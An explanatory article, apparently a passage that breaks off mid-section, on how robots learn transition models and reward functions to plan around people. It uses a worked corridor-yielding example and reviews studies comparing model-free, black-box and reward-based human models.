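# Learning Transition Models and Reward Functions for Robots That Plan Around People

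## The planning problem and what the robot does not know

Robots in hospitals, warehouses and kitchens and on roads have to choose their actions while the people around them choose theirs. A robot's planner, the software that compares possible actions by predicting their outcomes, needs a transition model and a reward function. The transition model (or domain dynamics) gives the probability of each next state of the world, given the current state and the robot's action, so it has to account for what people will do. The reward function gives a number for each state and action that measures how good it is for the task or for the person. Around people, the robot usually knows neither exactly, because no sensor can measure what a person intends or wants. Engineers can write both by hand, or the robot can learn them from data.

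### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which goes back to work by Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard around 1960. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), a transition probability and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probability, written here as T(s′ | s, a), is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The state must contain everything relevant to what happens next. For a robot sharing a corridor with a person, that means at least the positions and speeds of both.

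The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after fifteen steps is worth about 2 now.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The best achievable value V satisfies Bellman's equation:

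V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The expression in brackets is the action-value Q(s, a), which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. A robot that has Q takes the action with the largest Q. Q depends on both the reward function and the transition model, so a mistake in either one affects the plan in the same way, by making Q wrong.

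### A robot and a person in a corridor

A deliberately small example makes this concrete. A robot meets a person in a narrow corridor. It may wait, for a reward of 2, or pass. Passing earns 10 if the person yields, which happens with probability p, and costs c if the person does not, because the two then block each other or worse. There is only one decision, so discounting drops out (the delay is already in the 2). Passing is better when

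10p − c(1 − p) > 2, that is, when p > (2 + c) / (10 + c).

With c = 20 the robot needs p above 0.733.

Suppose the robot estimates p at 0.8 but the true value is 0.6. It passes, expecting a reward of 4, and gets −2 on average, when waiting would have given it 2. Underestimating p also reduces the reward. If the robot puts p at 0.7 when people in this building yield nine times in ten, it waits and gets an average of 5 less at every meeting than it would by passing. Now suppose p is correctly estimated at 0.8 but c is wrong. Passing is better than waiting only if c is below 30. If the designer set c to 20 and the right value for a blocked corridor is 50, the robot passes when it should wait, and more data on yielding would not correct the mistake.

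It is not safe to assume that p is close to 1. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 participants, working in pairs, built block towers in a cramped workspace while a robot crossed between them. The study took place in Michigan and Toulouse, with a different robot at each site. Many planners are designed on the assumption that people share the work of avoiding a collision, but the participants often did not return the robot's cooperation, and performance suffered. Because they had a task to finish, the finding does not establish a value of p for a hospital corridor, but it is evidence against designing a planner that relies on people to cooperate.

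The same study found that the standard score for motion predictors, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, did not reliably indicate how well the robot would navigate. The corridor example suggests one possible reason. An error that moves the estimate of p from 0.95 to 0.80 does not change the robot's plan, but a much smaller error, from 0.75 to 0.72, reverses it.

### When the person's goal is hidden

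An MDP assumes that the robot sees the whole state. It does not see where the person is going. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops the assumption. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, a survey of the field, add to the MDP a set of observations, a model O(o′ | s′, a) of how likely each observation is in each state, and a starting distribution over states. In place of the state, the robot works with its belief state b, the probability of each possible state given everything it has done and observed. After action a and observation o′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

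b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / η

where η only makes the probabilities sum to one. The sum pushes the old belief through the transition model, and the factor in front of it favours the states in which the observation was likely.

A person's goal fits this scheme well. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) built a robot arm that helps a user steer it towards one of several objects. The state consists of the arm's position, which the robot knows, and the user's goal, which is hidden. The user's steering inputs are the observations. For pedestrians, the update in *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (2022) multiplies the belief in each possible destination by a probability proportional to how much closer the person's last movement brought them to that destination.

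Suppose the person in the corridor is heading either for a side door, in which case they yield with probability 0.95, or for the exit behind the robot, in which case they yield with probability 0.5. If both goals are equally likely, p is 0.725 and the robot should wait. The person then steps towards the side door. Someone who wants the door takes such a step with probability 0.8, and someone who wants the exit does so with probability 0.3, so the robot's belief that the person wants the door rises to 0.4 / 0.55, or about 0.73. That raises p to about 0.83, and the robot should pass. The step changes the robot's belief about this person without changing its transition model.

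Planning over beliefs also gives the robot a reason to gather information. Lauri and colleagues use a standard teaching example in which an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the right answer 85% of the time. Opening a door blindly has an expected reward of −45. After listening once, opening the likelier door still has an expected reward of −6.5, but after two reports that agree, this rises to about 6.7. A car that slows before a junction to see what a pedestrian will do is similarly giving up time for information.

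Exact solutions are practical only for problems with up to a few dozen states, so robots use approximations, some of which remove the incentive to gather information. Javdani and colleagues chose one that plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. A robot using it never acts in order to learn, which suited their setting because the user constantly supplies new steering inputs anyway.

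### Whose dynamics, whose reward

The terms "transition model" and "reward function" each cover more than one thing. Stratton and colleagues write the robot's motion and the people's motion as separate functions. One gives the robot's next position from its controls, and the other predicts the people's next positions from the recent movements of everyone present. Engineers understand the motion of a rigid robot well, but they understand people's motion less well because people respond to what the robot does.

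A simulation in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (Baldo, Castri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what goes wrong when a model does not separate physics from people's responses. At a corridor junction, the robot measured the free gap and, if it was too narrow, sometimes flashed a light to ask people to make way. Pedestrians and abandoned suitcases narrow a gap equally, but only pedestrians move for a light. Over 100 crossings, the robot got through 63% of the time when it had signalled and 84% when it had not, which made signalling look harmful. But suitcases both made the robot signal more and blocked its way. When Baldo and colleagues compared crossings with suitcases only to each other, and did the same for crossings without them, the estimated effect of the signal became positive. The simulated pedestrians always obeyed the light, so the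 result shows how a robot might misread its own records, not how real pedestrians respond.

Dragan (2017) writes in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* that a car treating other drivers as moving obstacles becomes so cautious that it may never merge. In a driving-simulator study, a car that planned with a model of how drivers would react earned significantly more reward than one that treated them as obstacles.

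People also act on their own idea of how things work, which may be wrong. Researchers call this idea a person's internal dynamics. In Javdani and colleagues' user model, the person steers as if only the joystick moved the arm, although the robot adds its own movements. In the corridor, someone who believes that the robot always stops at the last moment may keep walking without being inconsiderate.

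Dragan gives the robot and the person separate reward functions, and each may not know the parameters of the other's. In driving, the two compete for road space. She argues that a robot meant to help someone should pursue what that person wants and treat the reward its designers wrote as evidence of that, because people are bad at specifying what they want. Javdani and colleagues' results with a robot arm partly support her. Users finished faster and steered less with their method than with a simpler one, but tended to prefer the simpler one, citing the loss of control under the other. The robot's cost function could penalise departures from the user's input, but it still missed part of what users cared about.

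In the corridor example, 10, 2 and c are part of the robot's reward. The person's reward determines how often they yield, which helps determine p. If the designers want the robot's reward to account for startling people, c also depends on the person's preferences.

### Chance and model uncertainty

A robot may be unsure whether a person will yield because yielding is partly a matter of chance, or because the robot does not know how often people in that place yield. The second case is model uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which transition model or reward function is correct, and more data can reduce it. Many papers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric (relating to chance) and the second epistemic (relating to knowledge).

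For a single meeting, the distinction may not affect what the robot should do. If c is 20, a robot that knows p is 0.7 expects a reward of 1 from passing and 2 from waiting, so it should wait. A robot that thinks p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 should also wait, since the average is again 0.7. But only the second robot could gain by watching people first, because the first already knows p. If the second robot learned that p is 0.9, it would pass and expect 7. If it learned that p is 0.5, it would wait and get 2. The average is 4.5, so knowing p would raise its expected reward by 2.5 per meeting.

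Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend a similar way of counting in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" each to mean several different mathematical quantities. They would start from the decision, measure uncertainty by the expected loss of the best action under present beliefs, and ask how far new data would reduce that loss.

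How random a person's behavior looks also depends on what the model includes. If the state holds only positions and speeds, whether a person yields may look random. A model that also records whether the person is looking at a phone might predict it rather well. Rawat and Rust describe how economists have long built models in which a choice follows strictly from everything the person knows but still looks random to an observer who sees only part of that information.

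The robot also does not know a person's hidden goal, but that goal belongs to one person on one walk, whereas an error in the yielding rates recurs at the next meeting. The same mathematics can handle both. Lauri and colleagues note that a planner can add unknown model parameters to the hidden state. This is the idea behind Bayes-adaptive planning, which keeps a probability distribution over models and accounts for what the robot would learn from each action.

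### The Boltzmann choice model

To get from what a person wants to a probability such as p, the robot needs an assumption about how people choose. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) names Boltzmann rationality as the most common one among models that credit people with goals. Under this assumption, a person picks an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

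Here Q is the value to the person, not to the robot. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. *SHARP* (2021), which uses the model inside a robot planner, also calls β "model confidence". Nobody can observe β directly, but its value can decide whether the robot waits or passes. If yielding is worth 1 more to the person than walking on, β = 1 gives p = 0.731 and the robot waits, while β = 2 gives p = 0.881 and the robot passes.

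The formula has several justifications. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that it is the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that assumes least) under certain constraints imposed by observed behaviour, and that it also follows if agents must spend energy to find out which option is best. Economists derive it by adding to each option's value a random term that the person sees and the observer does not. In that derivation, the person makes no mistakes and β reflects the observer's ignorance.

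One weakness of the model is that its probabilities depend on how many similar options are listed. *LESS is More* (2020) considers a person who can go left or right around an obstacle. Both ways are equally good, so the model gives each a probability of 0.5. If three nearly identical routes are listed on the right instead of one, the probability of going left drops to 0.25, though nothing about the person has changed. The same problem arises in the corridor. If stepping aside and walking on are equally good for the person, p is 0.5. A programmer who splits stepping aside into three slightly different manoeuvres raises p to 0.75, which is high enough for the robot to go forward.

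*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* stresses that the model also handles systematic mistakes badly. The model assumes that people slip occasionally and that serious slips are rarer than minor ones, so it does not fit someone who makes the same poor choice every time.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In the version Dragan describes, the robot keeps a probability for each candidate reward function. As the person acts, the robot raises the probability of the reward functions under which the Boltzmann model makes the observed actions likely.

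### Where the models come from

For most of the field's history, people wrote these models by hand. Lauri and colleagues report that in human-robot interaction an expert typically specifies all or part of the POMDP. For example, the designers of *PORCA* (2018), a planner for a car among pedestrians, split the transition function into a vehicle part and a pedestrian part. They listed the pedestrians' possible destinations, included standing still as an extra intention, and added Gaussian noise to the predicted positions. They set the reward for a collision at speed v to −1000 × (v² + 0.5). This formula sensibly penalises fast collisions far more than slow ones, but the designers chose the constants 1000 and 0.5 themselves.

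In some projects, the robot learned part of the model and experts specified the rest. In one that Lauri and colleagues review, a table-clearing robot learned from interaction data how a person's trust in it changes, which let it predict when the person would step in. In another, a robotic wheelchair kept a set of candidate POMDPs and narrowed the set as its user showed it the right action.

Learning is most appealing where experts have the least information. An engineer can measure how quickly a robot brakes, but how often visitors to a particular clinic step aside, and how much they mind a robot brushing past, vary with the place and the person. Dragan doubts that anyone could give a robot an accurate model of each person in advance. Rewards can be hard to write even for familiar chores, such as cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust repeat from an earlier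 paper.

Learning does not always improve prediction. Stratton and colleagues point out that on standard prediction benchmarks, assuming that pedestrians keep their current speed and direction has done about as well as leading learned predictors.

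## Choosing how to model the person

If assuming that pedestrians keep their current speed and direction works about as well as a learned predictor, a designer may question how detailed a model of people needs to be. The robot can do without a human model and learn from experience which of its own actions work well. It can also use a black-box human model, which is trained to reproduce recorded behaviour without assuming that people pursue goals. A reward-based human model assumes that people approximately maximise a reward function, and the robot learns only the weights in that function. The designer has to choose early because the options differ in how much data they need and in whether the robot must practise on people to get it.

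### What each option assumes

Learning without a human model, usually called model-free learning, assumes almost nothing about people except that those the robot meets later will behave like those it practised on. In the corridor, with c = 20 and a true p of 0.8, passing earns 4 on average and waiting earns 2, but each individual pass earns either 10 or −20. The robot therefore needs about 144 passes to reduce the standard error of its average to 1, which is half the difference between passing and waiting. It and the person block each other in about 29 of those passes, which is tolerable in a simulator but hardly anywhere else.

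A black-box model estimates p itself. For this one decision, it needs as many observations as the model-free robot does, since the reward varies only with yielding. But the observations can come from other robots' encounters with people, or perhaps from people meeting each other. And if the designers raise c to 50, the robot can compute a new plan from the same p, whereas the average reward that the model-free robot learned becomes useless. In practice p depends on speeds, distances and what the robot does, so engineers fit a neural network to many recorded encounters. This is sensible when the recordings cover the situations the robot itself will create, a condition that is easy to overlook.

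Suppose that the person gets a reward of 3 for avoiding a blockage and −1 for each sideways step, and that they follow the Boltzmann choice model with β = 1. If getting out of the way takes two steps, p is 0.731 and the robot should wait, but if it takes one, p is 0.881 and the robot should pass. A robot that has inferred these rewards in corridors where people needed two or three steps can predict what they will do where they need only one. A black-box model has nothing to guide its extrapolation to that case. The reward-based model is therefore attractive when data is scarce and the designers have a fair idea of what people care about. However, if people also dislike turning their backs on the robot and the model has no term for that, training it on more data will not add the missing term.

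A reward-based model also needs an assumption about how people reason about the robot. In principle, the person and the robot are playing a game in which each anticipates the other. Dragan argues against modeling the person as solving this game because the computation is intractable, the game usually has several equilibria when the two want different things, and people do not decide that way in everyday tasks. For driving, she instead assumes that the person takes the robot's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it.

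A crude assumption about the person can still be useful if the robot keeps correcting for it. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a robot avatar. The robot assumed its partner would follow the best joint plan, but people often didn't. When the robot recomputed the plan after every target the person reached, the pair finished significantly faster than when it kept its original plan.

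### Merging in front of another driver

The most direct comparison of the three options is *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019). They used a simulated driver, so they knew exactly how the "person" behaved and could choose whether each learner's assumptions held.

The robot's car starts in the middle of three lanes, behind two trucks that occupy the middle and right lanes. The person's car is behind the robot's, in the middle or left lane. The robot does best by moving left in front of the person, who then makes room. If it waits for the person to go by, it loses much of the reward for forward progress. Swamy and colleagues chose this task because a robot can do well only if it predicts how it will influence the person.

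The simulated driver plans five steps ahead and weighs five things: distance from the other car, distance from the lane edges, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. It also knows the robot's plan, which is a strong assumption. Write u_R and u_H for the two plans, x for the current state, R_R and R_H for the total rewards, and θ for the weights on the five features. The reward-based learner then assumes

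u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ)

and chooses the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R)). It carries out the first action, observes what the person does and plans again. It estimates θ by inverse reinforcement learning from records of the driver responding to another vehicle.

Three black-box learners plan in the same way, but a neural network takes the place of u_H*. Its inputs are the recent history, the current state and the robot's plan. The three differ only in their data:

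- The off-policy learner uses a fixed set of encounters recorded in advance, as the reward-based learner does.
- The on-policy learner alternates between fitting the network and driving with it, adding its own encounters to the data each time.
- The idealised learner also receives encounters produced by the best possible robot policy, computed with the true driver model. Swamy and colleagues admit that this "cheats". They included it because recordings of people driving among people might sometimes supply such examples.

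The fifth learner has no human model. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free algorithm that repeatedly runs its policy and shifts it towards actions that earned more reward.

The reward-based learner needed the least data and learned to merge in front of the person. The off-policy and on-policy black-box learners barely improved. Only the idealised black-box learner came to rival the reward-based learner, with about ten times the data. Even that result is a little unclear, because according to the text it matched the reward-based learner's performance, but according to a figure caption it waited, on average, for the person to pass. PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data and never caught up.

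Two features of the set-up widened these gaps. All the model-based learners were given the physics of the car, which PPO had to learn, so PPO's deficit reflects more than its lack of a human model. Practice on an empty road, which Swamy and colleagues did not count as data, hardly helped PPO. The reward-based and black-box learners had also trained on the person driving alone before the comparison began. In this environment, that was enough to give the reward-based learner a very good start, but Swamy and colleagues say they do not know how easy such pre-training would be in other environments.

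### Covariate shift

The two ordinary black-box learners fail because of covariate shift, meaning that the situations the robot meets when it acts on its model differ from those in the training data. A predictor can score well on held-out recordings and still be wrong in the situations that the robot's own actions lead to.

Errors also compound when a model predicts several steps ahead, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Suppose a predictor errs with probability ε per step while the situation resembles its training data. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar territory and it errs at every step after that. Over a horizon of T steps, a first mistake at step t spoils T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

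ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2.

This bound is O(εT²), the form in which Swamy and colleagues quote it from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011). With ε = 0.01, it is 0.15 wrong steps for T = 5 and 12.75 for T = 50. If mistakes did not cause further mistakes, the figures would be 0.05 and 0.5. The bound describes the worst case, and a predictor that recovers from its errors will do better.

Over the five steps of the merge study, this growth is modest. The larger problem was probably the selection of encounters in the data. A network trained on few examples of cars cutting in front of the person has little basis for predicting that the person will brake. If it predicts a collision, the planner waits. The on-policy learner then records another encounter in which the robot waited, and its model becomes more accurate about waiting. The corridor robot that sets p to 0.7 when the true value is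 0.9 has the same problem if it learns only from its own passes, because it never passes and so gets no data to correct its estimate.

The reward-based learner avoids this problem because it does not need to have seen the merge. Once it has learned from other encounters that the driver dislikes being close to another car, it predicts that the driver will make room. The reward-based model also did better when Swamy and colleagues trained the models on one driver and tested them with another, even if the second driver behaved quite differently.

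### Drivers who do not fit the model

Real people will not match the assumed reward function, so Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight modified drivers, including one who planned less far ahead than the robot assumed, one whose view was obstructed and one who drove aggressively. The reward-based learner still performed surprisingly well, and the black-box learners did not outperform it.

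But the reward-based model did not always predict better. Swamy and colleagues attribute part of its success to wrong predictions that happened to suit a planner with a short horizon. For example, suppose an aggressive driver holds his ground for six steps and then gives way. If the robot plans five steps ahead with an accurate model, edging over would only lower its predicted reward, so it stays put. With a model that wrongly predicts he will yield at once, the robot starts to merge, replans at every step, and is in position when the gap opens. A longer horizon would remove this advantage, and if the driver never gave way, the same error could cause a crash. Swamy and colleagues also point out that in other tasks, a reward-based model might work especially badly with a short horizon.

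An earlier version of the study shows that the results depend heavily on the task. In that version, the robot came up from behind and tried to get the person out of its way. The on-policy black-box learner almost matched the reward-based one, using about a hundred times the data, and did better when the driver was different enough. With a driver who minded cars in front and behind less than cars alongside, the black-box learner was ahead after 900 samples. With a myopic driver who planned a single step, the reward-based learner settled on changing lanes to get past after about 250 samples. The black-box learner was ahead by the 500th sample and eventually found that it could push the other car out of the lane. The gap was largest with a panicking driver who stopped whenever a car came within two lengths behind. The black-box learner changed lanes and passed at full speed, while the reward-based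 learner barely got past the stopped car.

Swamy and colleagues replaced that task after realising that most wrong predictions still led to the right plan, because most of them predicted that the person would move aside. They still expect black-box models to perform better on average once there is enough data. Their evidence comes from simulated people in one driving task at a time, with deviations they invented themselves. It supports starting with a reward-based model when data is scarce, but it doesn't establish when to switch to a black-box model in a real application.

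### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later work has tested parts of the same choice, but seldom all of it. *AToM* (2025) presents a motion predictor for long interactions between people and robots, and argues that few researchers compare predictors by their effect on the robot's plan. It reports gains in safety and efficiency as well as accuracy.

The case for doing without a human model has become stronger where simulation takes little compute. *CaRL* (2025) describes a driving policy that learned from 500 million simulated samples on nuPlan, a benchmark for driving planners. It scored about 93 both in traffic that replays recordings and in traffic that reacts, and was the first purely learned policy to beat PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, in both. Simulation makes it practical to collect that many samples, but somebody still has to model the people, because their behaviour is now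 part of the simulator.

The reacting cars in that test follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a suitable distance from the car ahead. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) objects that such cars cannot react to vehicles in the next lane, so they can hide a planner's weaknesses and bias rankings. The merge in Swamy and colleagues' study depends on that reaction. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM drivers with learned ones. On the harder test set, PDM-Closed beat a learned planner called Diffusion-Planner by 75 to 69 in IDM traffic but lost by 67 to 76 in the new traffic. PDM-Closed extends an IDM planner, so it may have benefited from traffic that drove by similar rules.

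Learned drivers may not always be the best choice for training a robot. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) fitted rule-based and black-box drivers to recordings from German motorways and trained a separate robot policy with each. The rule-based drivers almost never crashed, while the three black-box drivers crashed in 45% to 63% of cases. Covariate shift could explain these crashes, although the study did not isolate the cause.

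Yet these reckless drivers were often useful to train with. Policies trained among them generally coped with rule-based traffic, while policies trained in rule-based traffic did worse among black-box drivers. The policy trained in IDM traffic earned less reward, even in IDM traffic, than policies trained with any of the other rule-based or black-box models. Jiang and colleagues suspect that difficult traffic makes policies more robust, but only up to a point. Drivers who accelerated and swerved at random crashed even more and made poor training partners. The pattern was less clear in the object-handover task, and none of the usual measures of realism were a reliable guide to the most useful model. All the testing took place in simulation, against other fitted models.

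The best recent comparison that includes both reward-based models and real people is *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help someone build a house in Minecraft without telling it what the house should look like. PPO failed again, building at most 7% of the house even with extra help from the researchers. An assistant that learned to predict the person's actions and goal, and used those predictions to search ahead, built 27%.

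Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight models of the human player. Two were reward-based and learned to build as efficiently as possible. Three were black-box models trained by behaviour cloning on up to 18 sessions with five people, so they learned to copy the action recorded in each situation. The other three were hybrids that used piKL, which searches for actions that earn reward but starts from the cloned model's prediction of what a person would do.

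| Human model | Prediction error on people building alone (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-based (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Black-box, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Hybrid, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The error is a cross entropy. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, 1.89 means that the black-box model typically gave the person's actual next action a probability of about 0.15, against about 0.001 for the better reward-based model. But the black-box model built at half the human pace, which Laidlaw and colleagues suspect was due to compounding errors. The hybrid was slightly less accurate on single actions but came close to human performance over a whole session. Hybrids also seemed to produce the best assistants. In a study with real players, the assistant trained with the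 hybrid in the table significantly reduced the number of actions players needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 4.0 for an expert human helper.

The driving and Minecraft studies tested different things, so the reward-based models' poor results in Minecraft do not contradict the driving result. The simulated driver maximised a reward, and the learner fitted that reward's weights to the driver's behaviour. In Minecraft, the models had the correct reward and saw no human data, so the study tested whether people build near-optimally. People do not, and they can also place the same blocks in many equally good orders.

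*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) also mixes the two approaches, in the card game Hanabi. Its artificial players began as copies of human players and then trained further, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. They played better than the copies and still predicted human moves well. Without the penalty, training produced players that were weak or did not work well with people.

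A hybrid is probably the most promising of these choices for a robot with a modest set of recordings, but its search needs a reward function. In Minecraft, the hybrid used the same blueprint of the house that the players had on their screens, but a robot in a corridor has no such record of what the person wants.

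## Learning the transition model

A robot can learn what people tend to do even if it has no record of what they want. It needs recordings of the situation, the action that the robot (or someone in its place) took, and what happened next. Engineers choose the state variables, collect the recordings, fit the transition probabilities to them, and keep a measure of how uncertain the fit is. People's comparisons between behaviours can also provide information about transitions, but recordings are the usual source.

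Leaving a relevant variable out of the state can mislead the robot, as the abandoned suitcases did in Baldo and colleagues' simulation, but every extra variable leaves less data for each estimate. If the corridor robot records distance in three bands, its own speed in three bands and whether the person is looking at a phone, it has 18 yielding rates to estimate, and ten encounters leave at least eight of them with no data. To limit covariate shift, the recordings should include the actions the robot will later take.

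### Counting transitions

With a few discrete states, we can fit the model by counting transitions. Let n(s, a, s′) be the number of times that action a in state s led to s′. The transition probabilities that make the data most likely are the observed fractions, n(s, a, s′) / Σₓ n(s, a, x), where x ranges over all states. These estimates are too extreme when data is scarce. If the robot has met two people and both yielded, the estimated probability of yielding is 1, and the robot would plan as if everyone yields.

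A Dirichlet prior avoids this by giving each possible next state a starting count α(s′). Each observed transition then adds one to the count of the state it led to. The result is a probability distribution over transition models, with the mean

T(s′ | s, a) = [α(s′) + n(s, a, s′)] / Σₖ [α(k) + n(s, a, k)]

When there are only two outcomes, statisticians call this a Beta distribution. Suppose people have yielded to the corridor robot in eight of ten encounters. A uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely beforehand, has starting counts of 1 and 1, so the robot's distribution for p is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75. With c = 20, passing has an expected reward of 2.5 against 2 for waiting, so passing looks slightly better. But there is about a 40% chance that p is below the threshold of 0.733, which would make waiting better.

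If the robot will have only this one meeting, it should still pass, but one more refusal would lower the mean to 9/13, or 0.69, and make waiting the better choice. A slightly different prior would also make waiting better. For example, starting counts of 2 and 2, which mildly favour values of p near one half, give a mean of 10/14, or 0.71. If 80 people in 100 had yielded, neither change would affect the plan, and the chance that p is below the threshold would be about 7%.

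How much data is enough? Zheng, Wu and Lin (2018), in *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration*, give a bound. After w observations of a state and action, an observed fraction lies within d of the true probability with a chance of at least

1 − 2 exp(−d²w / 2)

They calculate that the robot needs 73,777 observations of that state and action for 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.01. When they drew that many samples from a made-up distribution over six next states, the largest error was 0.0023, so the bound is very conservative. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of the same form, requires about a quarter as many observations.

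Zheng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward a robot can lose by planning with an inaccurate model. In a problem with N states, H steps and a maximum reward of R, if every learned transition probability is within ε / (2H²NR) of the true value, the best policy for the learned model earns at most ε less than the best possible policy. For example, with six states, ten steps, a maximum reward of 10 and a permitted loss of 0.5, each probability must be correct to within about 0.00004. By their first formula, the robot would need more than four billion observations of every state and action to reach that accuracy.

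### Gaussian processes

Positions and speeds are continuous, so a robot almost never meets the same state twice and cannot estimate transition probabilities by counting. It has to assume that similar states lead to similar changes. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, makes that assumption explicit. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) describes PILCO, a method that uses a Gaussian process as its transition model to learn physical control tasks from little data.

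The input x combines the state and the action, and the output y is the change in a state variable. A function called the kernel specifies how strongly the changes at two inputs are related:

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

Here σ_f is the typical size of a change, and ℓᵢ is roughly how far input i can move before the old data stops being informative. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of recorded inputs, k* the list of values between a new input x* and the recorded ones, and σ_w² the variance of the noise. The prediction at x* is Gaussian, with

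mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ k*

The variance starts at σ_f² and falls according to how much relevant data there is near x*. To set σ_f, σ_w and the ℓᵢ, Deisenroth and colleagues maximise the likelihood of the recorded changes, averaged over all the functions that the process allows. Its logarithm is

log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ (K + σ_w² I)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + σ_w² I| − (n/2) log 2π

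where X is the set of recorded inputs and n their number. The first term favours a close fit, while the second penalises a model flexible enough to fit almost anything.

Suppose the corridor robot has seen one person, who stepped aside by 0.4 metres when the robot was 2 metres away. Let σ_f be 0.5 metres, ℓ 1 metre and σ_w 0.1 metres. For another meeting at 2 metres, the model predicts a step of 0.38 metres with a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, excluding noise. At 3 metres the prediction is 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.40, and at 5 metres it is about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.50, which is the prior. A planner can therefore use the standard deviation to detect that the single observation gives almost no information about a meeting at 5 metres.

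In simulation, PILCO learned to swing up and balance a pendulum on a moving cart with about 95% reliability after 15 to 20 seconds of experience, or 150 to 200 transitions at ten control steps per second. Earlier methods that learned the same task from scratch needed at least ten times as much experience. The success rate fell to about 83% when PILCO used a faster method of predicting several steps ahead that tends to understate the variance. Deisenroth and colleagues attribute the drop largely to overconfident predictions, which left the search stuck at poor policies.

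A pendulum is much easier to model than a person because its motion is smooth. This kernel does not fit well when someone keeps walking until the robot comes within a metre and then stops dead. The computation for each predicted step also grows with the square of the number of data points, and Deisenroth and colleagues switched to an approximation after 300 points. PILCO also treats model uncertainty as noise when it predicts ahead. This would mislead a corridor robot planning over many meetings, because an error in p, unlike noise, does not average out.

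### Ensembles of neural networks

Neural networks cope better with large data sets, but a single network gives no warning when an input is unlike its training data. Engineers therefore often train several, say five, from different random starting weights and sometimes on different random samples of the recordings. Network b predicts a mean μ_b(x) and a variance σ_b²(x) for the change. Training minimises

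Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − μ_b(xᵢ))² / 2σ_b²(xᵢ) + ½ log σ_b²(xᵢ) ]

which, apart from a constant, is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian likelihood. The variance of the combined prediction is the average of the σ_b² plus the variance of the μ_b across the networks. The average estimates how much people's responses vary by chance, and the spread between the networks is a rough measure of model uncertainty.

If the outcome is just whether the person yields, each network predicts the probability p that they will, and training maximises the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose five networks predict p as 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 when the corridor robot approaches at its usual speed. The data seems to determine this prediction fairly well. At twice that speed, which the robot has rarely tried, they predict 0.35, 0.60, 0.72, 0.88 and 0.95. The mean is 0.70, but the standard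 deviation between networks is about 0.21, compared with 0.014 at the usual speed. The robot needs more data on fast approaches before it can rely on that mean.

Close agreement among the five networks is weaker evidence than wide disagreement, because they learn from much the same recordings and usually share a design, so they can be wrong in the same way. If the recordings come only from staff who know the robot, the networks may all confidently and wrongly predict that visitors will yield as staff do. With camera images, engineers usually have the networks learn a compressed state as well, or start from a pretrained world model, a general model of how scenes change, trained on other data.

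### When the person's state is hidden

Counting transitions requires the robot to know which state it was in, but it cannot see whether a person is attentive or in a hurry. Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the current model to calculate how probable each hidden state was at each moment, refits the model using those probabilities as fractional counts, and repeats.

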